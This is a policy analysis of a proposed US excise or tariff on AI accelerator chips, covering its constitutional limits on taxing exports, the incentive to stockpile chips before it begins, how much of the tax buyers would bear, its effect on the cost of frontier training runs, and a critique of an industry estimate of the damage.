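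### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Constitution sets a firmer limit than trade agreements do because American courts enforce it. The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress can ban an export, as the Heritage Foundation's *Export Taxation Clause* notes, but it can't use a tax to regulate one.

Under the modern rule, a tax on goods in export transit is unconstitutional even if it treats exports no worse than anything else. The rule comes from another tax dispute involving IBM, *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996). IBM shipped products from the United States to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign insurers. Federal law taxed the premiums, as it taxed many other premiums paid to foreign insurers. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 that the government couldn't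 collect the tax on insurance for exports.

The Constitution's ban on taxing exports doesn't protect goods merely because they will later be exported. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on manufacturing cheese, even though the cheese was made under an export contract. In 1923 it struck down a tax on the sale of baseball equipment to a foreign buyer, because ownership passed just as the goods reached the export carrier. Congress could therefore probably tax a chip made in Arizona when it came off the packaging line, but not when the company sold it by handing it to a shipper bound for Germany.

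The government can still charge exporters for services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a harbor tax of 0.125 percent of cargo value as a fee for using ports. The Court unanimously rejected that defense because cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor. At that rate, the tax would be about $44 on a $35,000 accelerator and about 13 cents on a $100 pair of shoes, though their boxes might take up similar space.

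The same problem arose with the federal excise tax on coal, one of the taxes cited in a Congressional Research Service report (2012). Producers owe the tax when they sell coal from American mines. In 1998, a federal court ruled that the government couldn't collect it on coal already on its way abroad, and the IRS later accepted the ruling.

### Testing the China payments

The 15 percent payments on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China look like an export tax. The Tax Policy Center says they appear unconstitutional and doubts that the companies paid voluntarily, since they might not have received licenses otherwise. Trump recalled telling Nvidia's chief executive, "I want you to pay us something." Calling the payment a fee wouldn't resolve the constitutional problem, because a percentage of revenue is even less related to the cost of processing a license than cargo value is to harbor use. A federal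 statute also forbids charging for export license applications.

The government has one good argument about the Export Clause, which protects only goods exported "from any State". TSMC made these chips in Taiwan, and those shipped from there to China never left an American state. But that wouldn't give officials the authority to collect the money, because only Congress can impose a tax and it hadn't passed one.

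The 25 percent tariff that replaced this approach is easier to defend constitutionally. It is formally an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and it is due on arrival. The government could also compare it to the cheese tax, since the tariff is due before the chip starts its journey to China. The duty would apply even to an H200 that stayed in the United States for a non-exempt use.

A challenger would answer that the exemptions, the testing rule and the ban on refunds together aim the tariff at chips going to China. The Supreme Court said in 1886 that the Export Clause covers duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". It has also told judges to look at what a charge does rather than what it is called. If testing cost $200 per chip, the government could recover that $200 as a fee, but it could hardly justify charging $7,500. No court appears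 to have ruled on the question. The tariff's wording makes it easier to defend than the 15 percent payments, but its exemptions and testing rule make the outcome uncertain.

### Why export refunds are safe

A chip excise that exempts exports, or refunds the tax on them, would avoid these disputes. Existing manufacturers' excises let companies sell goods tax-free for export. The Constitution would require relief for some sales, as with the baseball equipment. A refund is probably optional for a chip that an American company imports and later ships abroad inside a server, but without one, American assemblers would be at a disadvantage in foreign markets.

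GATT also allows the refund. Under a note to Article XVI, exempting an export from a tax that the same product would owe at home, or refunding it, is not a subsidy as long as the relief doesn't exceed the tax. A company that had paid $3,500 on a chip could get $3,500 back. If it got $5,000, the extra $1,500 would be an export subsidy. Leonelli (2022) examines whether the European Union could refund its carbon charges to exporters, which depends partly on whether those charges count as taxes on products, as a chip excise would.

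Someone who wanted the tax to slow AI worldwide might prefer not to refund it on exported chips. Congress could try to tax every US-made chip during manufacture, wherever it was going, but chips shipped from Taiwan to foreign data centers would still escape the tax.

### Who can impose each charge

Only Congress can create a chip excise. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House and excise rates to be uniform across the country. Congress couldn't, for example, charge less for chips in Ohio than in Virginia.

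Congress can also impose tariffs and has given the president limited power to do so. Section 232 lets the president adjust imports only after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security, and it doesn't let him tax chips made in the United States. The January proclamation cites a provision that allows further action if trade negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days. That period ended on July 13, 2026, so Trump doesn't need to wait for negotiations to finish before imposing a broader tariff.

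In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law doesn't authorize the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used the law, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The majority held that tariffs are part of the taxing power, which belongs to Congress. It added that reading "regulate" to include taxes would make the law partly unconstitutional, because the law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

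The ruling leaves the chip tariff in place because that tariff rests on Section 232. The Court distinguished Section 232 from the law at issue in the ruling, noting that Section 232 explicitly mentions duties and gives the president broad discretion. In 1976, the Court upheld fees on imported oil under Section 232. A federal appeals court also allowed Trump to extend the steel tariffs to nails and other products made from steel, which is a useful precedent for extending a chip tariff to servers.

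Even so, three justices in the majority wrote that Congress delegates tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. If Congress wanted an agency to update the TPP threshold or an excise rate, it would be wise to say so plainly and set limits.

Importers have kept challenging Trump's other tariffs. Two small businesses sued in July over new duties that the administration tied to forced labor (The Korea Times, *2 US businesses sue Trump gov't over new Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). The US Court of International Trade ruled against temporary tariffs that Trump had justified by the balance of payments, and two businesses have asked an appeals court to uphold that decision (Law360, *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*).

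Nobody appears to have sued over the chip tariff itself, probably because few importers have had to pay it. Nvidia has had the most at stake, but the government it would sue also decides on its export licenses.

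## Stockpiling and the chips bought before the tax begins

An excise on new accelerators would not apply to chips that companies already owned when it began. Buyers would therefore have a reason to stock up before then, and owners of untaxed chips could profit if the tax made computing more expensive.

### How early it pays to buy

A company that buys a $35,000 accelerator just before a 10 percent tax begins saves $3,500 if the seller would have added the whole tax to the price. But it has to pay for the chip sooner. If it borrows at 8 percent a year and spends another 2 percent on storage and insurance, holding the chip costs a little under $300 a month. Counting only those costs, the company would break even if it bought almost a year ahead.

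Obsolescence costs much more. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows by 45 percent a year implies that computing power worth $35,000 today will cost about $24,100 in a year. A chip in a warehouse loses more than $1,000 of that value in its first month and earns nothing. The break-even point is

months = 12 × ln(1 + t) ÷ [ln(1 + i) + ln(1 + s) + ln(1 + g)]

where t is the tax rate, i the interest rate, s the storage cost, g the yearly growth in performance per dollar, and ln the natural logarithm.

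| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | 10 percent tax | 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 months | 27.7 months |
| 6 percent (2023 to mid-2024) | 7.4 months | 17.3 months |
| 45 percent (average since 2023) | 2.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 100 percent (roughly the pace since mid-2024) | 1.4 months | 3.4 months |

If chip prices follow their average trend, a company facing a 10 percent tax would try to buy 2.4 months' worth of chips just before the tax began. A shortage could lengthen that period by keeping chip prices from falling. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue.

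A company with spare space and electricity in its data centers can avoid most of these costs by installing the chips immediately and earning money from them, so it would buy as many as it could install.

*Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes* (Riker 2019), a US International Trade Commission paper, models the same trade-off between tariff savings and carrying costs for imports in general. In the model, when interest and storage each cost 5 percent per period, importers expecting a 25 percent tariff stockpile about 15 percent of what they import before it takes effect. If the expected tariff is 10 percent, they stockpile nothing because the carrying costs use up the saving.

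### What buyers did before earlier tariffs

Companies have started buying long before tariffs take effect. In *Tariff Front-Running* (2026), Carreras-Valle and Lee matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US importers. Imports and inventories began rising four quarters before the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, about the usual time between the opening of a trade investigation and the tariff. The companies were reacting to the prospect of a tariff, well before they knew its date.

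The response also depends on the product. After the United States announced higher tariffs on several Chinese goods in 2024, imports of electric-vehicle batteries rose more than 15 percentage points above normal, peaking two months after the announcement, while steel and aluminum imports showed no such surge. The Kansas City Fed (2025) explains that importers are more likely to buy early when a product comes mostly from the targeted country and is hard to replace, as is the case for accelerators. But Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian found more stockpiling of goods that store well, which suggests less stockpiling of accelerators because they go out of date so quickly.

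Chip stockpiling in early 2025 seems to have been modest, even though trade surged. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) reports that world trade in servers, graphics cards and related parts reached $272 billion in the first half of the year, 65 percent more than a year earlier, and attributes part of the first-quarter surge to early buying. The economist Dean Baker notes that real US investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 112.8 percent that quarter, or about 21 percent in three months. At the pace of the year to September 2024, it would have grown by about 6 percent over the quarter. If fear of tariffs explained the entire difference, companies bought about 12 days' worth of computers early.

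But most of the surge was probably ordinary demand. In the import figures published with the Federal Reserve's *Racing Against Tariffs* (2025), US imports of chemicals from the euro area show clear stockpiling. They tripled between December 2024 and March 2025, then lost most of that gain in April. Imports of computers and electronics from Taiwan were up by a third in March but kept climbing, and by May were almost double their December level. The data company CEIC found that computers and electronics had the biggest early surge of the three sectors it compared, but also the steepest fall in inventories relative to sales, so the goods weren't piling up in warehouses.

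AI companies also had less to fear from tariffs than most importers. The Minneapolis Fed reports that exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports in 2025. Buyers still had some reason to worry about future tariffs because the government was investigating semiconductor imports, and a KPMG economist told Marketplace (2025) that this could partly explain the rise in computer imports. The 2025 figures can't separate the effect of that worry from the effect of the AI boom, so they are weak evidence of how much buyers would stockpile before a chip excise.

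### Too few chips to hoard

Buyers can stockpile only as many chips as manufacturers can supply. In 2026 TSMC described a "really big demand-supply gap" in AI chips, according to Forkast, which expected advanced packaging to remain about 10 percent short of demand at the end of the year. A new order also takes months to manufacture, so if Congress announced a tax three months ahead, TSMC could do little to produce more chips before the tax began.

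American buyers could still outbid buyers elsewhere. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If American companies took half of everyone else's chips for three months, their supply would rise by 19 percent, or about 18 days' worth of normal purchases. In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports of AI equipment to the United States rose while its exports to other countries fell, and De Soyres and colleagues suggest that some shipments may have been redirected.

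Sellers can also draw on existing inventories to supply chips before the tax begins. In the first quarter of 2025, net exports added 8.6 percentage points to Taiwan's annualized growth, and falling inventories subtracted 7.1. De Soyres, Goernemann and Machol (2025) conclude that exporters in many countries met part of the rush from stock. The figures cover all goods, but Nvidia and its assemblers could do the same with finished accelerators.

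Scarcity also reduces the saving from buying early. In Riker's model, a 25 percent tariff causes no stockpiling if foreign supply responds only weakly to price, because foreign sellers then absorb much of the tariff. Sellers may also raise prices before the tax begins. If Nvidia raised its price by $1,000 just before a $3,500 tax, buying early would save $1,000 less per chip. Supply isn't completely fixed, though. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a tax announced a year ahead would give buyers and chipmakers more time to respond.

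### Who gains from untaxed chips

If a 10 percent tax raises the cost of new computing power by 10 percent, an old chip that does the same work becomes up to 10 percent more valuable. A cloud company with a million untaxed accelerators worth $20,000 each would gain up to $2 billion. The gain is smaller if chip designers absorb part of the tax, or if customers can rent computing in countries without the tax.

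Much of the gain from untaxed chips would go to the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power, and some would go to their customers. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A contract that fixed the rent until 2029 would let OpenAI benefit from the untaxed chips until then.

A new company has no chips or contracts from before the tax. If it buys 100,000 accelerators after the start date, it pays $350 million in tax that an established rival didn't pay for the same model. The rival's advantage is mainly that it is wealthier, which matters in an industry where companies compete by raising money for data centers. The saving doesn't necessarily let the rival charge less, because a company that uses an untaxed chip itself gives up the higher rent it could have charged someone else.

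Early buying would widen the gap between hyperscalers and startups, since hyperscalers have more cash, better credit and a stronger claim on scarce chips. Alessandria and colleagues similarly find that the cost of stockpiling discourages companies from entering a market where tariffs are uncertain. But even hyperscalers might have to borrow. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

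### How fast the untaxed share shrinks

The advantage of holding untaxed chips fades quickly because the industry is growing fast. If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and no chips are retired, the chips bought before the tax begins make up 40 percent of capacity (1 ÷ 2.5) after one year and 16 percent after two.

The 2.5-fold figure is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the capacity added each quarter. For the installed base, the better figure is its November 2026 estimate that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That estimate comes from chip sales, so retirement has to be added separately. If a fraction k of the old capacity survives each year and cumulative sales grow by a factor of G, the untaxed share after n years is

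kⁿ ÷ (kⁿ + Gⁿ − 1)

This assumes that none of the newer chips retire in the first few years.

| Yearly growth | Old capacity retired each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold | None | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold | 10% | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| 2.6-fold | 20% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.6-fold | 10% | 60% | 34% | 19% |

The growth rate of computing capacity affects the untaxed share far more than the rate at which chips are retired. If growth slowed to 1.6-fold a year, untaxed chips would still supply about a third of capacity after two years. Early buying matters less than growth: even if companies managed to move three full months of purchases ahead of the start date, the untaxed share after one year would be 49 percent instead of 38 percent.

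Nvidia's past sales show a similar decline. Its Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87 percent of the computing power of all installed Nvidia AI chips in late 2022 to 21 percent two years later, according to Epoch AI. That is a little slower than in the 2.6-fold rows, because Nvidia was still selling some Ampere chips in 2023 and its installed total grew only about 2.1-fold a year. Older chips lose share even faster in running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, untaxed chips would provide 22 percent of it after one year and 5 percent after two.

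### Four remedies

The usual remedy for stockpiling is a floor stocks tax, a one-time tax on goods already in inventory when an excise begins or rises. When the federal cigarette tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in April 2009, wholesalers and shops owed the 62-cent difference on each pack they held for sale. An equivalent tax on chips would remove the incentive to stockpile them before the excise begins.

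A floor stocks tax usually covers only goods held for sale or for further manufacture, so it would miss chips that a hyperscaler had stored for its own use. To reach those chips, Congress would have to tax any accelerator not yet in service, whoever owned it. Companies would then rush to install chips before the deadline, but electricity and building space would limit how many they could install. Congress could also tax installed chips to take back what their owners gained by buying early, but it would have to value each old chip, and the owners would object that they had bought under different rules.

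A short gap between announcement and start is a simpler way to limit stockpiling. If the tax began on the day the president signed it, buyers could stockpile only before then, while the bill moved through Congress. Companies acted on similar warnings before the 2018 tariffs. Congress could backdate the tax to the day a committee released the bill, much as it backdated the 1965 cut in the car tax for recent buyers. However, a sudden start would give importers little time to learn which models are taxable.

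Congress could instead phase in the rate. If it rose by two percentage points a year until it reached 10 percent, each increase would justify making only about half a month of purchases early, but companies would rush to buy every year. Khan and Khederlarian, in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes*, found the reverse under the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, when companies delayed purchases until each scheduled tariff cut. The US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which began in 1990, rose in steps, and Congress charged a floor stocks tax at each increase. Phasing in a chip tax would also give the lowest rates to the companies that bought first.

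An annual charge on chips would remove both the reason to buy early and existing owners' gain, because it would apply to old and new chips alike. At 8 percent interest, five yearly payments of about $877 are worth the same as $3,500 up front. The government would have to track chips in data centers every year, though it could limit the work by exempting small owners. A federal tax on owning chips might also count as a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A charge for using the chips would be legally safer, and the government already charges heavy trucks up to $550 a year for using the highways.

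A 10 percent excise would probably work best with an early effective date and a floor stocks tax on chips not yet in service. Installed chips could stay untaxed, since their share shrinks quickly. The case for an annual charge would be stronger if growth slowed or the rate were much higher.

### Resale, leasing and refurbishment

A manufacturer's excise is due once, so a company that bought a taxed accelerator could resell it in the United States without owing more tax. A chip bought before the tax began could also be resold there untaxed. Used chips from abroad should be taxable on arrival. Otherwise, a company could avoid the tax by running new accelerators in Canada for a week and importing them as used. An importer bringing back an already taxed chip could show its serial number and owe nothing, unless someone had claimed an export refund on it.

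Refunds for used chips need a limit. If a company could run an accelerator in Virginia for four years, sell it to a buyer in Brazil and recover the full $3,500 tax, it would have used the chip in the United States tax-free. The law could limit refunds to unused chips or reduce them for each year of use.

Leases signed before the start date also need a rule, because the tax might apply to rent on chips already in service under the existing rules on manufacturers' leases. Congress could avoid this by exempting any chip in service before the tax began.

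Repairing a taxed accelerator shouldn't trigger a new tax, but a workshop could turn an exempt chip into a taxable one. Chinese workshops already move processors from gaming cards to new boards with twice the memory, for use in AI servers. Under the heavy-truck tax, rebuilding a truck doesn't count as making a new one if the work costs no more than 75 percent of a comparable new truck's price. This exemption doesn't apply if the truck was untaxed when new and the work makes it a taxable type.

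The excise would encourage owners to keep chips longer because it raises the price of replacements. The effect is modest at 10 percent. On the average trend, the market value of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 3 percent a month, and an owner retires a chip when its earnings no longer cover electricity and upkeep. If the tax raised those earnings by the full 10 percent, the owner would retire the chip about three months later. At 25 percent, the delay would be about seven months. An annual charge would have the opposite effect, because owners would scrap any chip that earned less than the $877 due each year.

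## Who bears the tax and what it adds to the cost of frontier training

Most of the examples so far have assumed that Nvidia would add the whole tax to its prices. That would be a safe assumption if Nvidia sold its chips at cost. But it earns large profits on them and has a limited number to sell, so its shareholders could end up paying much of the tax.

### Four ways the price could respond

Suppose Congress puts a flat tax of $3,500 on an accelerator that sells for $35,000. In a competitive market, buyers order fewer chips when the price goes up, and makers produce fewer when they keep less of it. Economists measure each response by its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. If S is the elasticity of supply and D the elasticity of demand (leaving off its minus sign), a tax of t raises the buyer's price by x, the amount at which the two responses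 match:

D × x = S × (t − x)

The pass-through is therefore

x ÷ t = S ÷ (S + D)

If makers can produce any number of chips at the same cost, S is infinite and buyers bear the whole tax.

A monopolist chooses the price that earns it the most. With straight-line demand, each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales. If C is the cost of making a chip and A the price at which nobody would buy one, the monopolist's best price is (A + C + t) ÷ 2, so half the tax reaches the buyer. If demand instead has a constant elasticity E, greater than 1, the best price is

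P = (C + t) × E ÷ (E − 1)

The seller marks up the tax along with its other costs, and the price rises by more than the tax.

If a seller is already making all the chips it can and charges the highest price at which they all sell, adding the tax to that price would leave some unsold. The seller does better to cut its own price by the amount of the tax, so buyers pay the same as before.

That changes if only one country has the tax and the seller can ship its chips elsewhere. Let s be that country's share of world demand, and let d be the drop in the price the seller receives, which has to be the same everywhere. Buyers in the taxing country pay t − d more and buyers abroad pay d less. If both groups have the same elasticity, the chips that the first group gives up equal the chips that the second group takes when

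s × (t − d) = (1 − s) × d

Buyers in the taxing country bear a fraction 1 − s of the tax, where s is that country's share of new AI computing power. The US share is about 72 percent, so American buyers would bear about 28 percent of a US tax.

| Case | Rise in the US buyer's price from a $3,500 tax |
|---|---|
| Competition, constant production cost | $3,500 |
| Competition, S = 3 and D = 1 | $2,625 |
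| Monopoly, straight-line demand | $1,750 |
| Monopoly, constant elasticity of 3 | $5,250 |
| Full capacity, worldwide tax | None |
| Full capacity, US tax only | $980 |

In the last case, the government would collect about $252,000 for every 100 chips sold worldwide, because 72 of them would be taxable. Sellers would lose the same amount, $2,520 on each of the 100 chips. American buyers would pay about $71,000 more, and foreign buyers would pay $71,000 less. This split assumes that both groups are equally sensitive to price. If foreign demand were twice as elastic as American demand, American buyers would bear 44 percent of the tax.

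The monopoly results are for a flat tax per chip. A percentage tax has a pass-through of exactly 100 percent if demand has constant elasticity. In the earlier invented example with straight-line demand, the 10 percent tax had a pass-through of only 16 percent.

### Which case fits accelerators

Nvidia's gross margin is 73.4 percent, so competition clearly isn't keeping chip prices near cost. The suppliers of custom chips also earn high margins, which the analyst Stacy Rasgon puts at around 50 percent in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

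The constant-elasticity case, taken literally, doesn't fit either. A monopolist with Nvidia's margin would face an elasticity of 1.36 and would raise its price by $3.76 for each dollar of a flat tax. It's hard to believe that a $3,500 tax would add $13,000 to the price of a chip.

The full-capacity case looks like the best fit for the next year or so, because TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. Memory is scarce too. The price of computer memory chips rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. Nvidia's margins are high enough that earning a few thousand dollars less per chip would give it no reason to make fewer. Switching to AMD or Google chips wouldn't help buyers much, because those chips would also be taxed and need the same kinds of packaging and memory.

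Buyers have also committed themselves years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describe the commitments in Anthropic's IPO filing. Downing gives a larger headline figure of $800 billion for the company's chip contracts. Such commitments suggest strong demand, although a contract to rent computing isn't the same as an order for chips.

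A serious problem with the full-capacity case is that it assumes Nvidia already charges as much as the market will bear, while a long line of waiting customers suggests that it doesn't. If Nvidia could sell every chip at $45,000 but charges $35,000 to keep its customers loyal, it could add the $3,500 tax to its invoices and still sell everything, so buyers would bear the whole tax. There is some evidence of underpricing in the rental market, where customers who couldn't wait were paying more than those with long contracts. Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, according to Sacra, a company that sells data to investors.

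Once TSMC and the memory makers have built more capacity, the number of chips will depend more on what Nvidia finds profitable, and the monopoly cases will matter more. A reasonable guess is that American buyers would bear between a quarter and a half of a new excise while the shortage lasted, and more than half afterward. But they might bear all of it from the first day. The 1965 price studies, which found that most manufacturers passed on the tax cuts, can't settle the question because makers of refrigerators and car parts weren't short of capacity.

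Nvidia's shareholders might not bear all of the sellers' share. If Nvidia kept $2,520 less on each chip, it would bid a little less for scarce packaging and memory, so TSMC and SK Hynix could lose some profit when their contracts came up for renewal.

### What importers paid under recent tariffs

American buyers bore nearly all of the cost of the 2018 US tariffs. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) used monthly customs records to compare goods that became subject to tariffs with goods that didn't. Foreign sellers barely lowered their pre-duty prices to offset the tariffs, so importers paid almost the full amount.

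Steel was an exception. In a follow-up study, the same economists found that after about a year, foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to bear roughly half of the tariff. Steel mills are expensive to leave idle, so their owners may prefer a lower price to lost sales. Nvidia would have a similar incentive as long as its chips sold for far more than they cost to make.

Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020) found that washing machine prices rose by about 12 percent relative to other appliances after the 2018 tariffs. Dryers weren't subject to the tariff, but their prices rose by a similar amount because stores sell the two as a pair. Counting both increases, customers paid more than the full amount of the tariff. Nvidia sells accelerators in racks with its own processors and networking, so it could similarly spread a chip tax over the whole rack. A study of accelerator prices alone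 would then miss part of the increase.

Studies of the 2025 tariffs found results much like those for 2018. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared import prices across products and countries with different tariff changes. They estimated that Americans bore 94 percent of the tariffs from January to August, 92 percent in September and October, and 86 percent in November. The Kiel Institute, a German research center, used more than 25 million shipment records and put the share at 96 percent. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez tracked prices at large US retailers and found that they rose by only about a quarter of the tariff rate. Studies of prices at the border are the better comparison for accelerators, because accelerator buyers are companies that purchase at or near the import stage.

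Still, these studies are a poor guide to accelerators, because exemptions covered most AI-related imports in 2025. The United States also buys only about an eighth of the world's traded goods, so the formula for a tax in one country would predict that American buyers bear about 87 percent of the tax even if supply were fixed. Foreign sellers of shoes or furniture have many other customers, but Nvidia would have to find other buyers for the 72 percent of computing power that normally goes to the United States.

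### Where the money goes in training

The most detailed public breakdown, now a few years old, is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It estimates what developers spent on the final training runs of 41 leading models. For hardware, it counts only the value lost during each run. On average, accelerators made up 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy, other server parts 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. For four models from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the paper also includes the cost of experiments and staff. Staff costs, including shares given to employees, were 29 to 49 percent of that larger total.

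In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers, according to Epoch AI, so staff made up at most 41 percent of the two combined. The staff share was 25 percent at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 don't separate staff costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.945 billion of computing costs, $16.286 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, which means computing was about 53 percent of operating costs. Downing reports that most of the computing spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

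### The tax on one large run

Consider a training run that uses 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each accelerator costs $35,000, and its share of the servers and networking costs another $35,000. To turn purchase prices into yearly costs, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the cost of buildings by 0.13. The first figure is what a buyer would pay each year on a five-year loan at about 6.4 percent interest. The accelerators therefore cost

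100,000 × $35,000 × 0.24 × 90 ÷ 365 = $207 million

Epoch AI estimates that buildings cost $14 billion for every $30 billion of computing equipment. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff are assumed to make up 30 percent of the total.

| | Cost of the run | Share | Share for the four earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $207 million | 26% | 23 to 31% |
| Other server parts and networking | $207 million | 26% | 24 to 33% |
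| Buildings and power connections | $105 million | 13% | Not counted |
| Electricity | $34 million | 4% | 2 to 6% |
| Staff | $237 million | 30% | 29 to 49% |
| Total | $790 million | | |

The run in the table costs $448 million without buildings and staff, which is about right for a frontier run in 2026. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's hardware and energy at $40 million, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

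An excise would add only to the cost of accelerators. In the next table, the tax is 10 or 25 percent of the pre-tax price.

| Tax | Pass-through | Added cost | Increase without staff | Increase with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | $10 million | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | Full | $21 million | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 25% | Half | $26 million | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 25% | Full | $52 million | 9.4% | 6.6% |

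These increases are much smaller than the tax rates because accelerators make up about a quarter of the total cost. If buyers bore 28 percent of a 10 percent tax, the run would cost about $6 million more. If chips lasted three years instead of five, a fully passed-on 10 percent tax would add $33 million. The percentage increase wouldn't change much, because the rest of the equipment would also cost more per day. Excluding staff costs, it would be 4.1 percent.

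The developer would owe far more in the year it trained the model than the table shows, because the final run is a small part of its research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 10 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the run in the example were 10 percent of its developer's research computing, a 10 percent tax would add about $207 million to the cost of the whole program, the same percentage increase as for the run alone.

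A developer that buys its accelerators outright would also pay the tax up front. The full tax on 100,000 chips is $350 million, about 17 times the amount charged to the 90-day run.

### The trade association's 15.6 percent

The tech industry's main estimate of a chip tariff's effects, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), is much more alarming. It assumes that the government ends the data center exemption and applies a 25 percent tariff to chips and servers. It multiplies computing equipment's share of data center spending (78 percent) by the share of that equipment the United States imports (80 percent) and by the tariff rate, which gives a 15.6 percent tax on building a data center. CCIA's members include companies that would pay this tax, as The Next Web points out.

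The 78 percent figure is on the high side. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts servers, storage and networking at 65.5 percent of spending. Epoch AI's figures of $30 billion of equipment in a $44 billion data center imply 68 percent, which would lower the effective tax to 13.6 percent.

The 80 percent figure is the midpoint of the World Trade Organization's range of 70 to 90 percent. Customs data offer only a loose check. Hsiao's count of imported processing units is an annualized $286 billion, while applying CCIA's percentages to the hyperscalers' $700 billion of spending would imply $437 billion. But some of that spending is abroad, and the import count leaves out networking and storage, so the gap doesn't show that CCIA is wrong.

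A much bigger problem is the assumption that buyers bear close to 100 percent of the tariff. CCIA cites the concentrated supply chain and the lack of American alternatives, but a concentrated supplier with high margins can also absorb a tax. In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) argued that tariffs make no sense because computing equipment is in short supply. Sellers may bear much of the cost during a shortage, yet the update still uses an effective tax of 15.6 percent. If buyers bore half the tariff, the effective tax would be 7.8 percent, and if they bore 28 percent, it would be 4.4 percent.

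CCIA then estimates how much construction the tax would stop. Its study divides the planned buildout into three groups:

- Self-funded hyperscaler projects are 60 percent of the total, and 10 percent of them are lost.
- Developers that borrow heavily, such as CoreWeave, are 30 percent, and 40 percent of their projects are lost.
- Smaller corporate and shared data centers are 10 percent, and 20 percent of them are lost.

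The weighted average is 20 percent of $2.25 trillion, or $450 billion over five years. "Lost" includes projects that companies delay past 2030 or move abroad.

The loss rates appear to be judgments rather than measurements. The 40 percent rate accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points. CCIA supports that rate by noting that these developers typically expect returns of 11 to 19 percent and by citing one canceled project in Texas that was already short of financing. A 20 percent rate would reduce the total loss to $315 billion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's buildout that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, but one well-funded company is weak evidence about a developer that depends on borrowed money.

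CCIA's alternative scenarios also fit badly with its reasoning. It says the tariff would push projects over a financial cliff, which implies that a small tax should do much less damage per point than a large one. But it expects a 10 percent tariff, with an effective rate of 6.2 percent, to stop 10 percent of construction. That is 1.6 points of lost construction per point of effective tax, compared with 1.3 at the higher rate.

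The job estimate is even weaker. CCIA treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost national output, or $90 billion a year, and applies a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by half a percentage point when output falls 1 percent below its potential. With 170 million people in the labor force, that gives 243,000 jobs. But the rule describes recessions, when spending drops across the economy. Data centers employ few people for the money they cost, and the electricians who would have built them might find other work. The calculation also counts some of Nvidia's profit on chips as lost American output, although Nvidia could sell scarce chips abroad, and it leaves out the effects of how the government would use the tariff revenue.

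If CCIA is right about how strongly construction responds to cost, but equipment is 68 percent of spending and buyers bear 28 percent of the tariff, the loss would be about $22 billion a year and 60,000 jobs. Those figures still rely on the doubtful job rule, so they mainly show how much of the published estimate comes from pass-through.

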